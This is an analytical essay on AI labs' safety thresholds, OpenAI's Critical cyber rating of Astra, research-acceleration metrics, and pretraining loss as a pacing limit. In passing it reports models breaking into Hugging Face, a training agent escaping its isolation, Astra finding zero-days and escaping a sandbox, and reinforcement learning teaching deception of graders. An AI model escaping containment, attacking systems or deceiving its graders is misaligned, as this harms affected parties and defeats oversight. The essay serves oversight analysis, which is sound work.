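| OpenAI, cyberattack, High | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits "operationally relevant" flaws | Whether an attack works | "Reasonably", "relevant" |
| OpenAI, cyberattack, Critical | Builds "functional zero-day exploits" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and executes novel attacks from a bare goal | Whether an exploit works and nobody helped | "Many", "novel" |
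| Google DeepMind, cyberattack | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much the model helps people in a trial | "Sufficient", and the expected harm |
| OpenAI, AI research, High | Equals a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Output with and without the model | Whether the help is equivalent |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Time between models | "Superhuman", and what counts as a generation |
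| Anthropic, AI research | Could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | Cost, and pace on an agreed index | Whether AI caused the doubling |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or full automation of any team improving AI | Pace and cost | "Substantially", "fully" |

(A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't know about, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through it.)

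The cyberattack levels, except Google DeepMind's, are easier to test than the research ones, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but applying its cyber level still requires estimating how much harm criminals would do with and without the model.

The companies have set different thresholds for AI research. If a developer's progress ran at three times its old pace for a year and everyone agreed that AI was the cause, the developer would have crossed Anthropic's threshold. It would not have met OpenAI's speed test, which requires five times the 2024 pace, though OpenAI could still call the model Critical under its other criterion. Under Google DeepMind's wording, someone would have to decide whether a tripling is "substantial", though it would be hard to deny that it is.

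In practice, companies combine tests with judgment. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common methods. Evaluators can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, or simulate much of an attack. Experts then interpret the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group considers preset test scores along with all other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

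The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's rules require it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires adequate security for the model's files, but its other safeguards apply to the model's use and don't restrict further development. Anthropic promises security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development and an outside review of its risk report. It commits to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk.

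### The Astra decision

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions, and testing was continuing.

The rule for Critical models was incomplete at the time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had written in that version that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, 11 days after the Astra announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company therefore had to devise a standard for Critical models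 when it already had a model that might be one.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on the tools and networks the model could reach, and better protection for the model's files. OpenAI also began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, having previously required monitoring only during training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

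Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how one reads it. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company could argue that its new requirements were those safeguards and that work meeting them could continue. On a stricter reading, OpenAI had to finish the standard before resuming work. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide which reading was correct.

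It is also hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August it attributed the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Some of this work would have stopped even without a Critical level in the framework.

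According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. During this test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

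OpenAI could have found a way to avoid the rating, but it interpreted two doubtful phrases in the definition in the way that led to the more burdensome classification. The examples it published concern browsers and an operating system, and someone could argue that these aren't "many" critical systems. The definition also requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI summarized its finding as "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly easier standard to meet.

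OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. According to The Next Web, business customers in a program called Daybreak got it first, a version with extra guardrails was planned for paying ChatGPT users, and both versions blocked the most advanced cyber abilities. Only a small group of testers could initially use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also warned customers that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work. The American government had looked at the model before its release, but the process was voluntary and gave the government no power to withhold approval.

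The models that had already done damage had not been rated Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

Another stop followed in the autumn. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It did so because of what a model had done, without any new rating.

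### A threshold that Anthropic could barely rule out

In February 2026, Anthropic faced a harder judgment about a threshold then in its policy, AI R&D-4, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a detailed case explaining the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them.

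On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI could cite a working exploit as evidence, but no comparable event would show that a model can do everything a junior researcher does, since the job includes noticing that an experiment is pointless and remembering a month later why it failed.

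Measuring the effect on a company's output isn't easy either. A reader commenting at Redwood Research objected to asking what fraction of the work AI now does, because AI changes which work a company takes on. If engineers use a model to write hundreds of small tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, AI's share of the code rises steeply, but research may hardly speed up.

Anthropic partly avoided the problem by accepting the obligation without settling how to classify Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its determination. A company that was using vagueness only to escape the obligation would have had no reason to do this.

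Two weeks later, however, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version sets its threshold at the replacement of the entire research staff or a doubling in the pace of progress, and has no threshold for automating entry-level research.

### How the wording changed

| Date | Revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive unaided into a prompt for more testing | Looser |
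| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a danger and gives self-improvement its own category | Mixed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold back whatever competitors do | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI progress must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough | Harder to cross |
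| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds lower levels that call for lighter safeguards | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic excludes cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing | Harder to cross |

The July revision is the most technical. Anthropic gives the example of a field in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 81. If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly factor to three, and AI tools brought it back to nine, the tools have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without them, since three times three is nine. But the overall pace hasn't changed, so under the July wording the threshold isn't crossed.

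Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect one. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is reasonable, but the AI tools in this example would be just as powerful as those that produced 81-fold progress in a year in a field with plenty of chips. A government worried about what such tools could do if stolen would want to know about them in both cases.

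Critics see companies loosening their promises as their models approach the thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that one critic of OpenAI's 2025 revision said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. Anthropic's February rewrite is better evidence for this view. The company had promised to keep its models' risks acceptable even if other companies didn't, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the change as rolling back a commitment to pause. Anthropic made the change when it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its own research threshold. In a similar but minor episode in 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its new policy lengthened the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

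The developers reply that they wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew much about the dangers. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of its scenarios were theoretical. Anthropic says it set its original threshold for self-copying AI partly to have some threshold in place, and later decided that the ability didn't justify the safeguards it triggered. It says it lengthened the testing interval because the old one made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. As for the promise to hold back, it argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

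Both accounts fit part of the evidence. Google DeepMind added lower levels, and Anthropic gave an independent trust a veto over its choice of outside reviewers, which they would not have done if they revised only in their own favor. Anthropic also now publishes risk reports every three to six months whether or not a model crosses a threshold, so it already does routinely most of what AI R&D-4 would have required. But the threshold for AI research became harder to cross during the same months that AI was speeding up the research. The threshold's exact wording matters because METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has close to doubled, with a range of uncertainty that includes values on both sides of the threshold.

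Anthropic's public changelog lists each revision with a reason, so outsiders can check the direction of the changes. Google DeepMind announced the first three versions of its framework with press releases but not the fourth, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Declaring early and declaring late

Announcing AGI brings a company attention, but announcing that a model has crossed a safety threshold obliges the company to act, which takes time. One would therefore expect developers to announce AGI early and delay announcing that a threshold has been crossed, and vague definitions make both easier.

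OpenAI's behavior in September 2026 fits only half of this pattern. Brockman was quick to speak of AGI, and he let his listeners decide what standard to apply. But the company was also quick to declare that it had reached a threshold that obliged it to act, even though its evidence was incomplete and it interpreted its own definition loosely.

Declaring early may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The Hugging Face break-in had already forced the company to rebuild its security, and the release came within a month. Security firms also learn from a Critical rating that the model can find flaws nobody else has found, which is a selling point because OpenAI offers them special access. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. The simple theory leaves out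 these reasons for declaring early.

The same article reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were expected to go public, so that alone can't explain why they chose differently. Anthropic lacked a cyber threshold but still took precautions. In June it had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattack, and a company executive called the release "deliberately more conservative".

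The frameworks also give developers an incentive to let a competitor go first, because the company that follows may need fewer safeguards. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains the more protective of the two. Google DeepMind likewise takes into account what other public models can already do.

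People inside a company can influence the decision in either direction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, weeks before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The two cases differ most clearly in their evidence. OpenAI declared a threshold reached when its model had produced working exploits, which would have been hard to dismiss, while Anthropic declared one not reached when the answer depended on a subjective assessment of what counts as a researcher's work. This difference could arise because vague thresholds make it easier to declare late, or because automated research is harder to recognize than a successful attack. A better comparison would be OpenAI's decision on whether a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement,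 because the same company would be applying the same framework to a much more vaguely worded threshold.

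## What developers measure and publish about themselves

Three days after it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached another milestone, an "automated research intern". Brockman had left reporters to judge whether Astra was AGI, but this time the company published a definition and several figures. Anthropic published three measurements of its own work on 17 September. In November and December, both companies released their models' pretraining loss, a number that developers usually keep secret.

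Most of these figures relate to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Willison (2026) thought the term had become OpenAI's "new AGI", and noted that the company used the abbreviation RSI without explaining it. But recursive self-improvement is a process, so developers can measure at least parts of it.

### The automated research intern

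OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an automated research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is easier to apply than "generally smarter than humans", because someone with access could give the system a task and see whether it finishes. But OpenAI set no success rate and no limit on human help. A system that finished one three-day task in twenty, with a researcher correcting it every hour, would arguably qualify, as would one that finished nineteen alone. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and graded the result.

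The goal may also have become easier. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the planned system as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks of a few days. The September definition still specifies tasks of a few days, but with a human directing the work. "Autonomous" may have been the journalist's word, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI relaxed its standard.

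Most of the published figures measure activity:

| Figure, August 2026 | What OpenAI counted | What could raise it without better research |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Hours that agents ran, divided by eight | Slower agents, or several agents trying the same task |
| Over $600 a day for the median researcher | Use of AI models, at the prices outside customers pay | A more expensive model |
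| Over $7,000 a day at the 90th percentile | The same | Enthusiasts who leave many agents running |
| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | Experiments run | More computing power |

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday as more than three days of "research output" for every human day, which OpenAI hadn't claimed. If five agents each spend eight hours on the same bug and a researcher keeps one of the fixes, OpenAI's method counts five agent-workdays. A faster model could even lower the ratio. If it did the same jobs in half the time and researchers asked for nothing more, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6.

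Spending has similar problems. According to Willison's reading of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's daily spending stayed around $150 to $165 into July and then rose to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that employees had gained access to Astra. If so, the rise could reflect more use, a higher price for each request, or both. Spending is also very uneven. In a group of 100 researchers with OpenAI's median and 90th percentile, the top ten would spend at least $70,000 a day between them, and the lower fifty about $30,000 at most. An average such as 3.1 agent-workdays therefore describes the heavy users better than the typical researcher. ("Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure.)

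OpenAI also measured whether agents succeeded, which is a closer measure of research progress. It had an AI agent classify past sessions, grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some interventions may have corrected a serious mistake, while others may only have changed the request.

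This is the most informative of the figures, and a purely promotional announcement would probably have left it out. It still doesn't show that OpenAI met its own definition, because eight hours is one working day and the definition mentions a few days. Success rates can also rise because researchers learn which tasks to hand over. OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", but didn't name a score that would have counted as falling short.

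More activity doesn't necessarily make research proportionally faster. If a project takes six days of writing code and four days of deciding what to try and interpreting the results, agents that write code ten times as fast cut it from ten days to 4.6, so research goes a little over twice as fast. Even if the code took no time, the project would still take four days. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its metrics. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced.

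### Making the next goal checkable

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Kahn adds that the system could set its own research questions and would need less human input, though how much less is unclear, as it was for the intern.

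OpenAI could settle this in advance by publishing the number of tasks, the share the system must complete, the human help allowed and the maximum cost. For example, outside researchers could write twenty questions after the system's training had ended. The system and a team of human researchers would each get a month and the same computing power per question, and reviewers would compare the results without knowing which were the system's. The system would pass if its work was at least as good as the team's on ten of the twenty questions. OpenAI would also have to record every human instruction, since a person who chose the experiments would be doing much of the research.

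Such a test would be expensive, but the result of a much smaller one would depend too much on luck. A system with a 30 percent chance of matching the humans on each question would match them on at least half the questions about 16 percent of the time in a five-question test and about 5 percent of the time in a twenty-question test.

Gear Live suggests watching OpenAI's releases instead, arguing that better models arriving faster than before would settle whether AI is speeding up research. Outsiders can do this without permission, but release dates also depend on chips, marketing and safety. For example, OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer could have delayed a release even if its researchers were more productive than ever.

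### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents and intervene, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic gave a snapshot of all three. Claude leads 26 percent of the research and development work, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

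A share like this depends on the unit of work. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 tasks. If those take an hour each and the other 74 take four hours each, AI leads 26 percent of the tasks but only 8 percent of the hours. Deciding whether AI leads a task also requires judgment. If a researcher has an idea, Claude designs and runs the experiment, and the researcher rejects Claude's interpretation, careful observers could disagree about who led.

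The share would also rise, to 51 percent, if AI took on 50 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. But the share could understate AI's importance if the 26 tasks were the ones that used to delay all the others.

Researchers also disagree about how to convert faster work into faster progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood's writer guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough, and estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a figure of about eight. A fourfold gain could therefore mean that progress has almost doubled or that it has hardly changed, depending on which estimate is right.

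Oversight is hard to reduce to a single number because it depends on both how many actions are monitored and how well the monitors detect harm. A company could monitor 99 percent of its agents' actions with software that misses half of the harmful ones, or use excellent software but leave unmonitored the 1 percent of actions in which an agent has the most freedom. It could produce a useful figure by planting harmful actions and measuring how many the monitors caught, how quickly they caught them, and how often someone could still have stopped the action.

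A company's figures for how much computing power it uses for each type of work depend on how it classifies its projects. Training a model to find security flaws could count as safety research, product development or capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a classification meant to work even if companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

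OpenAI's own data show why a breakdown needs to cover everything. On 7 August, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, within the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the other models were already using almost three times as much computing power as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Someone who saw only the Astra figure would have thought that OpenAI had slowed down sharply.

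### Pretraining loss

The loss figures come from an earlier stage of development. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss depends on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average loss is 1.03. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the average loss, here about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as it would be with 2.8 equally likely tokens. The average loss is also called log-perplexity, and a lower value is better.

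Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a huge amount of text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting that text. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

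overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts them to probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Loss | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

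Loss has an advantage over most benchmarks because letting a model reason for longer doesn't lower it. It therefore avoids the kind of dispute that arose over Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. It also helped outsiders judge whether pre-training was still yielding improvements, which they had been unable to do. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart as rare evidence from inside a developer that it was.

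The chart also shows that loss has recently begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the 13 models for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

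The factor of seven is partly due to uneven progress in the earlier period. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most a year apart, and then barely changed for another year. The recent rate is still very fast, but it is at most about twice OpenAI's rate of improvement when it built GPT-4.

The measure also has the usual problem of construct validity. OpenAI's test measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, so a model trained on more code in the same style could score better without becoming generally more intelligent. The loss also doesn't show how much further it can fall, because nobody knows the lowest value that any model could reach. That value is above zero because some of what programmers type, such as an arbitrary file name, is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss is 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 was 59 percent of the possible reduction,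 but if it is 0.3, the fall was 33 percent.

### Pachocki's common limits and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki wants to use loss to slow AI development. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, a method he had warned in September was becoming less reliable.

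Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Anthropic also has its own version of a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures.

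| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although the two models have almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.90 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The three Claude models gained ten points between June 2024 and February 2025 with hardly any change in loss. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, they improved nearly as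 fast as the leading models at the time.

Anthropic calculates the index behind these scores itself, but a separate study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, supports the same conclusion. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's index rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of the leading closed models, but if it does hold for them, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial slowdown, but far short of the "stopping point" that Pachocki told MIT Technology Review the industry needs.

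Kaplan's second objection is that developers can move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict text very badly wherever a Z came up. If it gave the correct token a probability of one in a million at one point in every 200, its average loss would rise by about 0.07. A model that would otherwise score 0.70 could then score 0.77 and appear less capable than it is.

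A limit therefore gives a developer a reason to overstate its model's loss so that it can keep training, whereas a developer trying to impress investors has a reason to understate it. OpenAI published its first figures before any limit existed, so it had little reason to make its models look weak. Figures that developers publish after agreeing to a limit will need more checking. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be good, though weaker than some alternatives, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

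Companies' figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.72. If both losses then fall by 10 percent, the first drops by 0.10 and the second by 0.07, so even the slopes would be comparable only as percentages. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would solve this, if nobody trained on it.

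Kaplan's third objection is that companies under a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief quotes him. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results that a grader accepts, so it can teach the model to deceive the grader. Lorica notes that companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train. They might then make a large jump once the limit was lifted.

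Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two scientists disagree less than this exchange might suggest, because Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements", and his essay acknowledges that loss is hard to compare between companies and misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan's data are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but neither scientist wants such a limit.

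### What the figures add to the word AGI

When Brockman said "I think we're there", he made no claim that anyone could later show to be false. Pachocki's statement about the window between 0.68 and 0.70 is easier to test, because when OpenAI trains a model with a loss in that range, people can check whether its abilities have jumped. They may still argue about whether the jump was "transformative", since Pachocki wrote that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be.

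Published measurements can also reveal what a company wouldn't announce as a milestone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The charts thus showed roughly how far the company's internal models were ahead of its public ones, which no statement about an "AGI era" had conveyed.

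Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki acknowledged, but it also put pressure on other developers to publish theirs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days after OpenAI did. This is roughly what the economics of disclosure predicts, because once one company reports a good result, people start to take silence from the others as a sign of a bad one. But both companies had improving curves to show, and a developer whose progress had stalled would have had more reason to publish nothing.

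Continued reporting would therefore be more useful than the first figures. OpenAI has promised to remain open about its progress toward recursive self-improvement while changing its methods as it learns. If it improves its definition of a successful task, it should also recalculate the old success rates. Otherwise, readers won't be able to tell whether a higher rate reflects a better agent or a more lenient definition.

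Even a company with good data can misinterpret it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

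## What outsiders can verify, with and without access

How much an outsider can establish about a developer depends on access, which ranges from reading announcements to working in the company's offices. METR could dispute Anthropic's interpretation of its own threshold because Anthropic had shown METR the private version of a risk report, which hardly anyone else outside the company has read.

### Public evidence

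Anyone can test a released model, check a published proof, or read a company's accounts and job advertisements. These are good evidence that a developer has at least a certain ability. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased Claude model, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Other mathematicians can check such a proof without trusting Anthropic, but they can't learn from it how many attempts failed or how much the mathematician contributed. The published solutions might look the same whether a model solved 400 problems out of 500 or 400 out of 40,000.

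Public evidence is much worse at showing the most a developer can do. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company's spokesperson disputed the gap, and Anthropic's charts in December showed an unreleased model well above its best public one. Mills adds that no internal model yet far surpasses people in virtually every field.

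The gap can also hide a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a company releases its models two months after finishing them, and a year later waits five months. Its public models will have advanced by nine months of research in twelve months, so progress will look a quarter slower than it is. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that they made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate, but the scores of the unreleased models rule that out.

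Outsiders can learn little about the pace of research from spending because a company can use the same chips for very different work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two examples of how a developer might divide its computing power. In the first, 66 percent goes to making models more capable. In the second, only 20 percent goes to that work, and about half goes to serving customers. An investor reading the accounts could see the same bill for chips in both cases. Headcount has a similar weakness, since a new engineer may work on billing software or on training models.

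### Why outside estimates of training compute were too high

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders had long estimated it when developers kept it secret, and regulators had written it into law. On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

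A common rule of thumb shows how an estimate can go wrong:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and if a model uses only some of them on each token, the formula counts only those. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had no direct information about their size and worked partly from Anthropic's prices, its likely profit margin and how efficiently its chips run. He estimated 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which give 3 × 10²⁶. After Kaplan's disclosure, he changed these figures to 450 billion and 60, which give about 7 × 10²⁵.

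Assuming 31 percent fewer parameters and half as many tokens per parameter reduces the compute estimate by a factor of about four. A larger model uses more compute per token and is also trained on more tokens, so cutting the parameters by 31 percent roughly halves the total. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. Outsiders also tended to assume that a capable model had taken a lot of compute to train, whereas Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

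This matters for laws that use compute to decide which models to cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, so most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 may fall below it. The laws probably still cover Anthropic, because Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵, which covers more models.

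A fixed compute threshold also covers less each year, because better algorithms let developers match the same model with less computation. If a model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match it with 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. Nesov estimates that new methods gave roughly a threefold gain in 2026. To address this problem, SB 53 provides for a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but someone still has to adopt them.

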